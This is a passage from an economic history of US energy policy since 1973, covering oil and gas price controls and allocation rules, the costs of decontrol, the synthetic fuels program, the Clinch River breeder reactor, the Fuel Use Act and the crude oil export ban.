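The allocation rules of January 1974 obliged each supplier to go on serving whoever had bought from it in 1972. If a supplier had 90 percent of its 1972 volume, each ordinary customer was entitled to 90 percent of its own 1972 purchases. Farms, defence and other priority users came first, so filling stations lost more than the average. The later version of the rules, which GAO's *Gasoline Allocation* (1980) describes, generally required a supplier to apply the same fraction across the whole country. (GAO, the General Accounting Office, was Congress's auditor.)

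But a shortage changes where people need fuel. Drivers give up holidays before commuting, yet resorts still received their old share of the gasoline. The historian Daniel Yergin wrote that in rural and vacation areas "the only shortage was of tourists". In February 1974 the country was about 9 percent short of gasoline. Albrecht, Tabarrok and Whitmeyer (2026), in *Chaos and Misallocation under Price Controls*, digitised a survey of filling stations that the motoring association AAA conducted that month. About 10 percent of stations were out of fuel, 28 percent were limiting purchases and 62 percent were operating normally. In Connecticut and Massachusetts more than 90 percent were out of fuel or limiting purchases, while Idaho, Montana, Utah, Hawaii and Wyoming reported no problems.

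Without controls, traders could have bought gasoline in Idaho and sold it for more in Connecticut until the price gap closed. With the same ceiling everywhere, they had nothing to gain by moving it. Albrecht and colleagues estimate that having 9 percent less gasoline would have cost motorists about 2 percent of their normal spending on it, even if every gallon had gone to whoever valued it most. They estimate that sending it to the wrong places cost motorists a further 2.2 to 17.7 percent. The range is wide because nobody knows how much drivers would have paid when their supply fell by a third, the cut that the calculation assumes at stations that were empty or limiting sales. The calculation also assumes that the other stations met all demand at the controlled price. If they were also a little short, the loss was smaller.

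Rules for allocating crude oil made the shortage worse. In February 1974, with the embargo still on, the government began requiring any company with enough crude to run its refineries above 76 percent of capacity to sell the excess to competitors at controlled prices. Time's *Facing the Shortage Alone* reported that many smaller refiners then stopped bidding up to $20 a barrel abroad, because they expected to get oil at home for $7 or $8. Federal officials believed that the big companies were also cutting imports, to avoid selling cheaply to their rivals.

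The queues returned in 1979, and Verleger (1979), in *The U.S. Petroleum Crisis of 1979*, found that a lack of crude oil could not explain them. In the second quarter the United States imported 561,000 barrels a day more crude than a year earlier, which more than covered a fall in domestic output. Yet companies delivered 486,000 barrels a day less fuel, because they were putting 577,000 barrels a day more into storage than the year before. The price rules encouraged this by letting a refiner raise its gasoline price each month by the previous month's increase in crude costs, even on gasoline already in its tanks. Verleger calculated that waiting a month to sell was profitable whenever crude costs were rising by more than about half a cent a gallon, and in April they rose by two cents. The Department of Energy had also asked refiners to hold gasoline back for the summer and to build up heating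 oil. It also ordered the fifteen largest refiners to sell crude to smaller firms, some of which could not make gasoline.

The economists who discussed Verleger's paper at Brookings did not accept all of this. Arthur Okun thought it prudent to build stocks while Iranian supplies were uncertain, and Robert Lawrence thought companies would have hoarded without any encouragement. But most of the group agreed that the allocation system had worsened the gasoline shortage.

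West Germany, by comparison, had no price controls in the winter of 1973–74, so distributors could buy oil on the open market in Rotterdam and pass on the cost. Geschwind reports that heating oil tripled in price but nobody queued for gasoline. The higher prices hurt Germans, whereas Americans bore part of the shortage by waiting in line.

### What the controls cost

Arrow and Kalt estimated the yearly cost of the oil controls from prices in May 1979. On the demand side, they assumed that refiners use half a percent more crude when it costs them 1 percent less. Under that assumption, the entitlements subsidy added about 375 million barrels a year to imports, and those barrels cost the country about $0.5 billion more than they were worth to users.

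On the supply side, Arrow and Kalt assumed that a 1 percent higher price would raise output from existing wells by 0.1 percent and from new wells by 0.5 percent. On those assumptions, the country lost about $2 billion by paying $19 for foreign barrels that it could have produced for less at home. Paperwork cost companies and the government up to another $0.7 billion. These losses were modest in an economy of about $2.6 trillion. Early in 1980, Kalt and Navarro measured the damage in extra imports in *The Energy Crisis*, attributing 2 million barrels a day to discouraged production and 1 million to the import subsidy.

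The supply estimate looks too high in hindsight. American crude output rose only from about 8.6 million barrels a day in 1979 to 9.0 million in 1985, despite decontrol and much higher oil prices. Output from old fields would have fallen further without the higher prices, so decontrol did more than that rise suggests, and Knittel sees some evidence that it helped. But the record gives little support for a gain of two million barrels a day. Eckhardt was wrong that decontrol would produce no additional oil, but he was closer to the truth than his critics acknowledged.

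The gas ceilings probably did more harm, and for longer. Local gas companies dealt with shortages by refusing new customers, so existing users kept their cheap gas while families moving into new houses had to heat with oil or electricity. Davis and Kilian estimated the shortage using the heating choices of households in homes built in the 1990s, when any household that wanted gas could generally have it. From those choices they predicted how much gas earlier households would have used, given their homes, climate and fuel prices, and compared this with actual use. Demand exceeded sales by an average of 20.3 percent over 1950–2000, with the largest gaps in the 1970s and 1980s. The 2008 working paper put the cost of gas going to the wrong households at $4.6 billion a year in 2000 dollars. The journal version, Davis and Kilian (2011), lowered this to $3.6 billion, which still nearly tripled earlier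 estimates of consumers' net loss.

Their method counts some shortages that had other causes as effects of the price ceilings. Pipelines, for example, were already having trouble keeping up with demand before 1954. But the method includes a cost that a count of broken contracts misses, because households rarely replace a heating system. A family that the gas company turned away in 1975 might still have been burning oil in 1990.

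### Did the controls protect poorer households?

The best argument for the controls was fairness. When the exporters quadrupled the price of oil, owners of American wells stood to make billions from oil they had already found, at the expense of everyone who drove a car or heated a house. There is also a theoretical case. Albrecht and colleagues cite the economist Martin Weitzman, who showed in 1977 that rationing can serve people better than prices when their needs are similar and their incomes very unequal.

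American controls did not ration fuel by need. By 1979 they kept about $17 billion a year from oil producers. Arrow and Kalt estimated that about $8 billion of this went to consumers and about $8.5 billion to refiners, with the rest wasted. Richer households got more of the consumers' share than poorer ones because energy use rises roughly in line with income.

Arrow and Kalt then asked whether an egalitarian should still prefer controls. They counted a dollar as worth less the richer its recipient, so a dollar to an oil company's shareholders counted the same as fifty cents to a typical consumer. On that scale, decontrol would do $1.4 billion of harm a year by moving money from consumers to producers, and $1.9 billion to $2.6 billion of good through efficiency gains. The margin is thin enough that if output responded only half as strongly as they assumed, the lower estimate of the gains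 would fall to about $1.1 billion and controls would be preferable. Other considerations favor decontrol. Arrow and Kalt left out the time people spent in queues, and the waste from controls grows roughly with the square of the gap between the controlled price and the world price, which more than doubled in the following year.

Policymakers could also decontrol prices and tax the windfall profits. Arrow and Kalt pointed out that this would be fairer still, and Congress passed such a tax in 1980.

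Kalt and Navarro explain why the controls lasted so long anyway. In 36 Senate votes, mostly from 1975 and 1976, liberal senators tended to oppose decontrol, and so did senators from states with many refineries or high energy bills. Refiners who depended on the system joined consumers in defending it. Davis and Kilian found that senators from the Northeast and Midwest gave the most support to price ceilings on natural gas, though their constituents bore much of the cost. Households that had gas knew it was cheap, but others may not have known why they couldn't get it.

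### Decontrol, 1978–1993

Congress started with gas, passing the Natural Gas Policy Act of 1978. The act raised the price ceilings, extended them to gas sold within producing states, and scheduled most gas from new wells for decontrol in 1985. Supplies grew and the cut-offs ended. The act also created dozens of price categories for a single product. Congress did not vote to abolish the last of them until 1989, and the remaining ceilings ended on 1 January 1993. Prices did not "fly up" after decontrol, although politicians had warned that they would.

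Oil decontrol took less time. President Carter announced in April 1979 that he would phase out the price ceilings from June, the earliest date the 1975 act allowed. House Democrats passed resolutions to keep them, but the sunset clause now favoured Carter because extending the controls required a new law. President Reagan ended the remaining controls, which by then covered only 15 percent of crude, on 28 January 1981, eight months early. Nine members of Congress, three states and several unions and consumer groups sued to stop the order, but a federal court refused to suspend it. The 1975 act's restriction on crude exports outlasted the ceilings by more than thirty years.

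Nationwide gasoline queues did not return. When fast-growing Asian demand pushed oil prices to new highs in 2007 and 2008, American filling stations still had gasoline to sell.

### The four questions, and the missing price signal

The price controls were not worthwhile, and would not have been even if the depletion forecasts had been correct. If the supply of oil had been fixed, price ceilings would not have reduced production, and Arrow and Kalt's $2 billion supply loss would not have occurred. But the government would have been subsidising the use of a fuel that was about to run out.

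Ending the controls cost less than closing a power station would have, since there was no plant to write off, but it took a six-year political fight after President Ford first asked for it. The phase-out was also slow, and the economist Christopher Sims observed in 1979 that announcing higher prices in advance gave companies a reason to hold oil back until those prices took effect. From the start, the controls were also meant to curb inflation and to be fair, and neither aim depended on the forecasts. These were valid reasons, but the windfall tax served fairness better, and holding down the price of oil did not stop inflation.

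The ceilings also hid evidence that could have corrected the forecasts. Offering a higher price would have shown whether more gas could be found, but federal law forbade this for gas crossing state lines. Drillers looked for less gas, and proved reserves fell. Officials took the decline as a sign that gas was running out, which became an argument for keeping the ceilings. Forecasters also could not see how much energy users would save at world prices, because Americans were paying less. Some contrary evidence was available in the producing states, where buyers paid market prices and received most of the new gas.

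## 1973–1986: Synthetic fuels and breeder reactors built to production targets

While price controls discouraged American drillers and subsidised imports, successive presidents promised to do without imports. President Nixon set the pattern with Project Independence, choosing the 1980 deadline before officials had worked out how to meet it. Domestic wells alone could not replace imports, so planners looked to synthetic fuels, or synfuels, which are liquids and gases made from coal or oil shale. Oil shale is a rock that gives off oil when heated, and is a different resource from the liquid oil that drillers have since released by fracturing shale. The Department of the Interior's *Report to Project Independence Blueprint submitted by the Synthetic Fuels Task Force* (1974) warned that its cost estimates were based only on pilot plants and that such estimates had generally been too low.

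President Ford also set a goal before studying how to meet it. In January 1975 he announced a synfuels goal, which his staff put at a million barrels a day by 1985, and in February his budget office assembled a task force to study how to reach it. The task force's summary is in a White House file, Connor's *Recommended Telephone Call to Congressmen Teague and Mosher regarding Synthetic Fuels* (1975). The task force expected American oil and gas output to fall rapidly in the late 1980s, even with decontrol and new drilling in Alaska and offshore. It estimated that demand for synfuels would reach 5 million barrels a day by 1995.

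The task force correctly predicted that American oil output would fall, but it was wrong about the price of oil. It thought synfuels should be cheaper than oil and gas by the early 1990s, but oil sold for $12 a barrel in 1986. It had calculated what such a mistake would cost. The program might cost taxpayers nothing if exporters' prices kept rising, while a program of 350,000 barrels a day could cost $10 billion to $15 billion over twenty years if prices fell. The task force therefore advised starting at that size and deciding later whether to expand to a million barrels a day.

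### How the program grew to $88 billion

Ford also asked Congress for a $100 billion corporation to finance energy projects. *Fueled by Crisis* (Breetz, 2013) found that a young member of Vice President Nelson Rockefeller's staff had drafted the plan. Alan Greenspan, then Ford's chief economic adviser, called it "inappropriate" but conceded it had political appeal. By the time Ford announced it in September 1975, the alarm over the embargo had faded, and Congress never passed it.

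The second oil shock revived the alarm. Early in 1979 a House committee proposed a $2 billion synfuels plan, the full House passed one for $3 billion, and a Senate committee began to consider $5 billion. In July President Carter asked for $88 billion, in a plan that White House and Treasury staff had drafted in haste. Breetz calls this "bidding up", a contest between politicians to be seen doing something large about a crisis. Lobbies did not create the program. The oil industry and environmental groups opposed it, and the coal industry supported it only reluctantly. Lobbies do, however, often keep a costly program alive once people profit from it.

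The Energy Security Act, which Carter signed in June 1980, set up the Synthetic Fuels Corporation and gave it targets of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. According to Contratto's *A Billion Here, A Billion There*, a legal analysis from that year, up to $20 billion was available immediately. The corporation had until June 1984 to send Congress a production strategy, and if Congress approved it, the corporation could ask for up to $68 billion more. Supporters expected the first stage to produce ten to twelve plants, each the first of its kind, and the second to add about forty more that applied lessons from the first.

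Building the first plants before copying them was sensible, but the act's schedule left too little time to learn from them. The strategy was due three years before the first plants had to meet their production target, so Congress would have had to decide on the copies before most of the first plants had run.

The program's size had little to do with what plants cost. Hans Landsberg, the economist who had led the Ford Foundation's 1979 energy study, wrote in Resources in 1986 that the $88 billion came from rough calculations of what a windfall profits tax on oil would raise. By his account, a plant making 50,000 barrels a day would cost $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion, use 7 million tons of coal a year, and employ perhaps 4,000 people on a square mile of land. It would run an untested process at more than 1,000°F and 3,000 pounds per square inch. Nobody had built such a plant, but the 1987 target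 required ten, at a total of $35 billion to $45 billion, and the 1992 target required forty.

### Falling prices and abolition

The corporation started slowly. Its board had no quorum until October 1981, and its officials could not decide whether to pursue large output quickly or try a variety of technologies. Meanwhile, oil prices began slipping in the spring of 1981 and weakened further from the middle of 1982.

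In the spring of 1982 Exxon pulled out of Colony, a Colorado shale project and the largest synfuels venture planned. Landsberg and Michael Coda reported in Resources early the next year that Exxon's cost estimate had more than doubled from $3.5 billion. At the new estimate, each barrel would have cost about $100. American crude had peaked at about $34 a barrel in early 1981, so Colony would have lost money even at twice that price. Two large coal projects also lost their sponsors. None of the proposals in the corporation's first round survived past December 1982, though some sponsors tried again later.

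At the start of 1983 only two major plants were under construction, and both had received government help before the corporation existed. Together they were to make the equivalent of 32,000 barrels a day, about 6 percent of the 1987 target. Landsberg and Coda thought the delay might have been fortunate. If the corporation had moved quickly, the government might have had to choose between paying out on guarantees for unfinished plants and spending more to finish them.

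Late in 1984 Congress removed the 1987 target and cut the money the corporation could commit by nearly half. In December 1985 President Reagan signed a bill to close the corporation the following April, although the 1980 act had said that it would end "in no event prior to September 1992". Congress could easily break that promise because there were few plants, and so few owners and workers to defend them.

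### Price guarantees and loan guarantees

The government supported most synfuel projects with either price guarantees or loan guarantees. Under a price guarantee, it paid the producer the difference between an agreed price and the market price for each barrel sold. Under a loan guarantee, it promised to repay the lender if the borrower could not.

The difference between a price guarantee and a loan guarantee matters most when a plant fails. Union Oil was building a plant in Colorado to make 10,000 barrels of shale oil a day, and the government had guaranteed it a price of $42.50 a barrel. With oil at $12, the government would have owed $30.50 on every barrel, or $111 million a year, up to a limit of $400 million. But technical problems kept the plant from working, so by early 1986 the government had paid nothing. A loan guarantee on the same plant would have left the government with the debt.

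| Project | Form of support | Position in early 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Cool Water, California (gas from coal, for electricity) | Price guarantee, up to $120 million | Running well since 1984 |
| Union Oil, Colorado (oil from shale) | Price guarantee, up to $400 million | Not working, nothing paid |
| Dow, Louisiana (gas from coal) | Price guarantee, up to $620 million | Under construction, nothing paid |
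| Great Plains, North Dakota (gas from coal) | Loan guarantee, $1.54 billion borrowed | Sponsors in default, government running the plant |

Five energy companies borrowed $1.54 billion, three-quarters of the cost of Great Plains, through a Treasury bank and put in $493 million of their own. The Department of Energy guaranteed the loan. The companies finished the plant in December 1984 and it worked, but they judged that it could not be profitable without more help. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation agreed in principle to add a price guarantee. But on 30 July 1985 the department refused to restructure the loan because, GAO reported, it doubted that the deal would keep the plant running at a reasonable cost to taxpayers. Two days later the companies withdrew and defaulted.

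The government paid $1.64 billion, including interest, to repay the loan, according to GAO's *Synthetic Fuels* (1989). The department then owned a gas plant and ran it for just over three years at slightly above its design output. Revenue exceeded running costs by $110 million, mainly because four pipeline companies had signed 25-year contracts to buy the gas at prices that turned out to be above the market. The companies were therefore also paying for the project.

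In October 1988 the department sold the plant to subsidiaries of the Basin Electric Power Cooperative for $85 million and a share of future revenue. The department valued the whole deal at $600 million, but GAO valued it at $203 million. GAO excluded $300 million of tax credits that the buyer gave up and $82 million in cash that the government already owned, and it subtracted $15 million that the department gave the buyer as working capital. By GAO's figures, the government lost about $1.3 billion to $1.4 billion, depending on how much of the plant's cash it kept.

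Energy forecasters also wrongly expected the new owner to run out of cash in the early 1990s. Basin had its own reason to keep the plant open, because it sold the plant electricity and would have lost $37 million a year if the plant closed. The plant was still running in 2010, when its owner made a last payment to the government, according to EHS Manager's *Gas plant buries CO2 and billion dollar debt with fed gov't* (2010). The owner's payments depended on gas prices, so the government's final loss may differ from GAO's early estimate.

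Estimates of the synfuels program's cost vary widely because they count different things. Carter asked for $88 billion, and the corporation could commit $20 billion in its first stage. Congress cancelled most of that before it was spent. Great Plains was the largest cash loss, but its guarantee came from the Department of Energy, so counts of the corporation's spending leave it out. The full Great Plains payment plus the maximum payouts on the three price guarantees comes to $2.8 billion for the four projects, about 3 percent of what Carter requested. Bennett (2021), in *Synthetic Fail*, agrees that losses were limited, because projects tended to fail quickly.

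The program cost the government little partly because it failed. A price guarantee costs the government money only when a plant produces fuel and the market price is below the guaranteed price. If the corporation had met its 1987 target with fuel guaranteed at Union's $42.50 a barrel, the government would have owed about $5.6 billion a year at 1986 oil prices, or $22 billion a year if production had reached 2 million barrels a day.

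### Whether learning would have justified the spending

Landsberg argued that the corporation should have tried to find out what synfuels really cost and what problems they caused, instead of aiming for output. It should have built plants using many different technologies, big enough to reveal the problems but too small to matter as a source of supply. Some people had proposed this in 1980, and the main objection was that it would "fail to send the proper signal to OPEC". Landsberg thought the near-collapse of the larger program sent a much worse signal.

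He also thought abolition "could prove unwise" because he expected oil to become scarcer and its price to rise again, while experience would make fuel from coal cheaper. He argued that companies judged synfuels by the current oil price and would not wait for that, so the government had to preserve the knowledge.

Other economists had opposed the program from the start. In 1979 Joskow and Pindyck argued in *Synthetic Fuels* that if the producers with the most to gain would not build these plants, the government should not overrule them with taxpayers' money. Synfuels cost roughly twice as much as ordinary fuel, and the technology was not new. Britain had made shale oil in the 1850s, and Germany had made fuel from coal during the Second World War. Private companies could also raise the money, since the oil industry had already financed projects as large, such as the Alaskan pipeline. Joskow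 and Pindyck thought investors held back because they feared the government would cap the price of shale oil if it ever became profitable. They recommended ending price controls. If that was politically impossible, they preferred price guarantees open to any technology, and they warned that loan guarantees could be very costly if many borrowers defaulted.

Events supported them on the main point. Decontrol in 1981 removed the obstacle they had identified, and companies still abandoned synfuels when oil prices fell. Landsberg's long-run prediction has not done well either. When oil prices rose again after 2000, the new American supply came from fracturing shale.

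The two sides disagreed less than it seems about public spending for the sake of learning. Joskow and Pindyck accepted government funding for basic research. They also conceded that a few first-of-a-kind plants might be worth supporting, because regulators could not write sensible pollution rules until somebody had operated one. Landsberg's 1979 group had advised the government to pay for large demonstration projects only selectively. Cool Water, which worked and could cost the corporation at most $120 million, fits that advice best. In 2003, Joskow still called the 1980 act "probably the low point in contemporary U.S. energy policy".

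The program may also have damaged later ones. Diaz Anadon and Nemet (2013), in *The US Synthetic Fuels Corporation*, attribute a lasting loss of support for later energy technology to its perceived failure. Landsberg saw this beginning in 1986, when the government was tempted to drop synfuels entirely and kept only a research program of about $50 million a year and $400 million for cleaner coal burning. The corporation's share of the blame is hard to determine, since cheap oil would have reduced interest in alternatives anyway. But if Diaz Anadon and Nemet are right, the harm from an inflated target can extend beyond the money spent on the program.

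### Breeder reactors and the forecast of scarce uranium

Since the 1940s, the government had been making a larger bet on scarcity, the breeder reactor. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that ordinary reactors mainly use. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. A breeder reactor surrounds a core of plutonium with a blanket of uranium-238. Each plutonium atom that splits releases several neutrons. One splits another atom to keep the reaction going, and spare ones turn uranium-238 into new plutonium. The reactor can therefore make more fuel than it burns, and in principle it can get up to a hundred times as much energy from a kilogram of uranium as an ordinary reactor does.

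Breeder reactors would be very valuable if uranium were scarce. In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran federal nuclear research, forecast that the United States would have about 2,000 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2008. It believed that American uranium could support less than 1,000 gigawatts of ordinary reactors, so breeders would have to supply the rest. *Fast Reactor Development in the United States* (Cochran, Feiveson and von Hippel, 2009) points out that 2,000 gigawatts would have generated about four times the electricity Americans used in 2008. Actual capacity that year was about 100 gigawatts. Even if the commission was right about uranium, the country needed only about a tenth of the ordinary reactors that American uranium could fuel.

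Uranium proved more plentiful as well. *Fast Breeder Reactor Programs* (Cochran, Feiveson and colleagues, 2010) cites an international survey that put the world's known uranium available at up to $130 a kilogram at 5.5 million tons, up from 4.7 million in the previous survey. Reactors used 67,000 tons in 2007. The price had passed $130 in the late 1970s because buyers expected a nuclear boom. When the boom didn't come, they sold off their stockpiles, and for most of the next quarter-century uranium cost less than $50.

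Breeders would have struggled even with expensive uranium, because fuel is a small part of the cost of nuclear power. At $130 a kilogram, uranium adds about 0.3 cents to the cost of a kilowatt-hour. A breeder costs at least 25 percent more to build than an ordinary reactor, or about $1,000 more per kilowatt of capacity. Spread over its output, at a yearly capital charge of 10 percent, that adds

$100 ÷ (8,760 hours × 0.9) ≈ 1.3 cents per kilowatt-hour.

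On those figures, and ignoring other differences in fuel costs, uranium would have to reach about $560 a kilogram before the breeder broke even. Until late 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission's planners assumed that the breeder's extra building cost would disappear within fifteen years. In 1977 officials estimated instead that the breeder would always cost 25 to 75 percent more to build, which implied a break-even price of $450 to $1,350 a kilogram. The breeder would therefore be economical only if uranium was extremely scarce and there were many reactors.

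There was also evidence that the reactors would be troublesome. Most breeders use liquid sodium as a coolant, which burns in air and reacts violently with water. After trying a sodium-cooled reactor in a submarine, Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built the US nuclear navy, concluded in 1956 that such reactors were "expensive to build, complex to operate" and slow to repair. Fermi 1, a commercial breeder near Detroit, had a partial core meltdown in 1966. After repairs, it produced 3.4 percent of its potential output in 1971.

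### The Clinch River project

In June 1971 Nixon made a working demonstration breeder reactor by 1980 the highest priority of his energy program. The plant was to be built on the Clinch River in Tennessee, with a group of electric utilities sharing the cost. The next target was a commercial breeder industry by the mid-1980s.

The target limited what the country learned about other breeder designs. In 1972 Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a federal research centre in Tennessee, proposed spending $350 million over eleven years on a different breeder, in which the fuel circulates dissolved in molten salt. It had already run a small molten-salt reactor for four years. The commission refused, partly because it wanted to develop fewer designs and partly because the molten-salt reactor would breed fuel more slowly. Slow breeding was a serious drawback only if nuclear power grew as fast as the commission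 forecast.

Clinch River's estimated cost rose sixfold in eleven years.

| Date | Estimated total cost | Spent so far |
|---|---|---|
| September 1972 | $0.7 billion | |
| 1974 | $1.7 billion | |
| End of 1980 | $3.2 billion | $1.0 billion |
| December 1982 | $3.6 billion | |
| September 1983 | $4.2 billion | $1.7 billion |

GAO's *Analysis of the Department of Energy's Clinch River Breeder Reactor Cost Estimate* (1982) noted that the 1982 figure also left out the plutonium to fuel the reactor. As with Great Plains, the companies had a limit on their losses that the taxpayer lacked. The utilities' contract fixed their contribution, and the government had to cover almost all of any increase. The utilities were to pay about 40 percent under the first estimate, but by 1983 they were responsible for only about 8 percent.

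President Carter tried to stop the project in 1977. India had set off a nuclear explosion in 1974 with plutonium it had separated with American help, and Carter feared that trade in plutonium fuel would help other countries do the same. His advisers also told him that the forecasts of nuclear growth and uranium shortage were greatly exaggerated. In the American Presidency Project's *Clinch River Breeder Reactor Statement*, Carter calls the reactor "premature, technically outmoded, and unnecessary" and complains of having to spend $15 million a month on it. Congress kept funding the project, which bought and stored components for a plant it had no permission to build.

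The strongest argument for continuing the Clinch River breeder was that it would help preserve nuclear power as a long-term option. In 1981 GAO told Congress that if it wanted to keep that option, it should build and operate a demonstration breeder, though not necessarily Clinch River. That was reasonable while anyone still expected uranium to run short within decades. But the project's cost kept rising. At the end of 1980 it needed another $2.2 billion. Less than three years later, after it had spent $0.7 billion more, GAO's *Private Financing for the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1983) put the remaining cost at $2.5 billion.

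President Reagan had restarted the licensing in 1981, but conservatives who supported nuclear power began to criticize the reactor's economics. According to a 1982 study for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, uranium would have to cost nearly eighteen times its price at the time for breeders to break even. Congress ended funding in October 1983. The United States lost about $1.7 billion on a reactor that never operated, but it avoided spending the remaining $2.5 billion.

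### Breeder spending worldwide

Britain, France, Germany, India, Japan and the Soviet Union also ran breeder programs, and estimates of total spending worldwide differ by a factor of two. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *History and status of fast breeder reactor programs worldwide* (2010) gives more than $50 billion, including more than $10 billion each by the United States, Japan and Russia. An article by members of the same panel of arms-control experts, reprinted in CNDP's *Its time to give up on breeder reactors* (2017), gives about $100 billion in 2007 dollars.

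The gap comes partly from what governments chose to report. Rich countries together declared about $50 billion, but that includes research on ordinary reactors as well as breeders. It also omits Russia's $12 billion, and France declared only $1 billion although its Superphénix breeder alone cost an estimated $14 billion. The published figures can only place total spending on breeders between $50 billion and $100 billion.

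No country had a commercially competitive breeder by 2010, though Russia and India were still building demonstration plants because they worried about uranium supplies. Gennadi Pshakin, who wrote the chapter on Russia in the 2010 study by Cochran and his colleagues, did not share his co-authors' pessimism about the future of breeders.

In the United States, supporters of breeder reactors found another use for them. Without its uranium blanket, the same kind of reactor can destroy the plutonium and other long-lived elements in nuclear waste, and in 2006 President George W. Bush proposed building some to do this. Every 100 gigawatts of ordinary reactors would have required 40 to 75 gigawatts of these waste-burning reactors. The Obama administration dropped the plan for early construction but kept the research. In 2009, Cochran and colleagues described the new designs as mostly paper studies.

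## 1975 to now: Fuel bans, ethanol mandates and long power contracts

Taxpayers lost money directly on Great Plains and Clinch River. Four other measures of the period relied less on public money, because Congress mostly told private companies what they could burn, what they could export and what they had to buy. Congress restricted crude oil exports in 1975. On 9 November 1978 President Carter signed laws to keep natural gas out of power stations, exempt ethanol in motor fuel from tax, and make electric utilities buy power from independent producers. Supporters of these laws expected oil and gas to become scarcer and more expensive for decades. Congress has since repealed most of the gas restrictions and the export ban, but utilities still have to buy independent power and refiners still have to use ethanol.

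### The ban on gas in power stations

Joskow recalls that in the late 1970s many people thought of natural gas as a "premium fuel" that utilities should not waste on making electricity. A 1974 law already let the government order power stations to convert to coal, but by 1977 no existing station had done so under the law, according to GAO's *Less Regulatory Effort Needed To Achieve Federal Coal Conversion Goals* (1981). In April 1977 Carter proposed taxing the oil and gas that utilities and large factories burned, and returning the money to those that converted. Congress dropped nearly all of the taxes but kept the prohibitions on burning oil and gas in the Powerplant and Industrial Fuel Use Act of 1978.

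The act banned oil and gas as the main fuel in new power stations and large new industrial boilers. Existing power stations had to stop burning gas by 1 January 1990. It also restricted decorative gas lamps.

The Fuel Use Act also allowed many exemptions, which Gordon (1979) describes in *The Powerplant and Industrial Fuel Use Act of 1978*. A company could burn oil or gas if coal would cost substantially more than imported oil, and the Department of Energy's draft rules set that margin at 30 percent. It could also qualify if local pollution rules prevented it from using coal, if the plant ran only during peak demand or emergencies, or if the electricity supply would otherwise be unreliable. Plants that produced both heat and electricity could apply as well. The company had to prove its case with a great deal of evidence. Tiano, Komarow and colleagues (1983), in *Report of The Committee On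 Coal Conversion*, count only 21 petitions in 1982, of which the department granted 16.

Few companies applied, partly because they were buying few new boilers and partly because oil and gas had become expensive. Between 1978 and January 1981, the price utilities paid rose by 154 percent for oil, 77 percent for gas and 27 percent for coal. Oil then cost 3.8 times as much as coal, and gas 1.8 times as much. Utilities expected 97 percent of the capacity they added in the 1980s to use something other than oil or gas, and GAO concluded that they preferred coal to the other fossil fuels mainly because of its lower price.

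The best available guide to how much coal capacity the act itself added is a Department of Energy forecast from November 1978. The department expected the act, taken alone, to cut oil and gas use by 2.2 quads a year by 1990. After allowing for the higher gas prices that Congress had just approved, it expected a cut of only 1.3 quads, the energy in about 55 million tons of coal. The forecast also covered factories, but if power stations had made the whole 1.3-quad saving, they would have had to generate 130 billion kilowatt-hours a year from coal, at 10,000 Btu of fuel per kilowatt-hour. That would have taken about 23 gigawatts of capacity running 65 percent of the time, compared with roughly 300 gigawatts in the whole American coal fleet in 1990.

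The true figure was probably lower than 23 gigawatts, because the forecast predates the second oil shock and the decontrol of oil prices. Gordon expected the act to change little in the power industry. The department wrote in its report on 1982 that it was "difficult to attribute any specific reduction" in oil or gas use to the act alone.

Clay, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Carbon Rollercoaster*, give the law more weight. They note that plants built after the act burned almost only coal, and they count the act among the regulations that raised American carbon emissions. But high oil and gas prices would have produced the same pattern, and their history does not separate the effect of the law from the effect of prices. They also blame the higher emissions on opposition to nuclear power, which grew after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania.

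As a side effect of the act, older plants under federal orders to stop burning oil or gas escaped some of the clean-air rules that applied to other plants, which made conversion to coal much cheaper. In 1981 Congress ended compulsory conversion but let companies request such orders, so a utility could seek a ban on its own use of oil in order to burn coal with weaker pollution controls.

Congress also repealed the 1990 deadline in 1981. GAO's *Off-Gas Provisions of the Powerplant and Industrial Fuel Use Act* (1981) surveyed the utilities that would have had to meet it. They planned to apply widely for exemptions, and many would have switched to oil if the department refused them. The ban could therefore have raised the oil imports that Congress wanted to reduce.

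The remaining prohibitions would have mattered more after 1986, when oil and gas were cheap again. The Reagan administration had been asking for repeal since February 1983, in a bill that also dealt with the disputed issue of gas prices. President Reagan signed the repeal on 21 May 1987 and spoke of "returning fuel choices to the marketplace" (Reagan Library, 1987). Power stations more than doubled their use of gas between 1988 and 2002. One rule from 1978 survives, according to the Department of Energy's *Power Plant and Industrial Fuel Use Act*: any new plant meant to run around the clock must still be able to use coal or another alternative fuel, though its owner certifies this without an inspection.

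The act would have achieved little even if gas had been running out. Scarcity would have made gas expensive, and utilities would have chosen coal without a law. The act could have helped only while price ceilings kept gas artificially cheap, and Gordon argued that Congress should have removed the ceilings instead.

### The crude oil export ban

The Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975 extended oil price controls and blocked most exports of American crude oil. While the controls lasted, the ban kept producers from selling abroad at the higher world price. After the controls ended in 1981, the ban had very little effect. The United States imported millions of barrels a day and its own output was falling, so few producers wanted to export and nobody had much reason to campaign for repeal.

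Shale drilling changed this after 2008. Shale wells produce light crude, but many Gulf Coast refineries had invested in equipment for the heavy crude they expected to import. Suppose light crude sells for $100 a barrel in Europe and costs $4 to ship there (both figures are invented). A Texas producer who is free to export can get $96, so American refiners have to pay about that much. Under an export ban, the producer has to accept whatever American refiners offer, and they offer less as they run out of capacity suited to light crude. *Lifting the U.S. Crude Oil Export Ban*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, describes a glut of this kind pushing American crude below international prices.

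Drivers gained almost nothing from the cheaper crude, because the ban did not cover gasoline and diesel. Refiners could sell those abroad, so they had no reason to charge less at home. Çakir Melek, Plante and Yücel (2017), in *The U.S. Shale Oil Boom, the Oil Export Ban, and the Economy*, modelled trade in several kinds of crude oil and found that the ban reduced exports only from 2013 to 2015. The ban made American light oil too cheap and led refiners to process too much of it, but had a negligible effect on fuel prices and national output. In a later version, *Resource Booms and the Macroeconomy* (2018), they estimated that the shale boom raised national output by 1 percent between 2010 and 2015, even though the ban was in place for most of that period.

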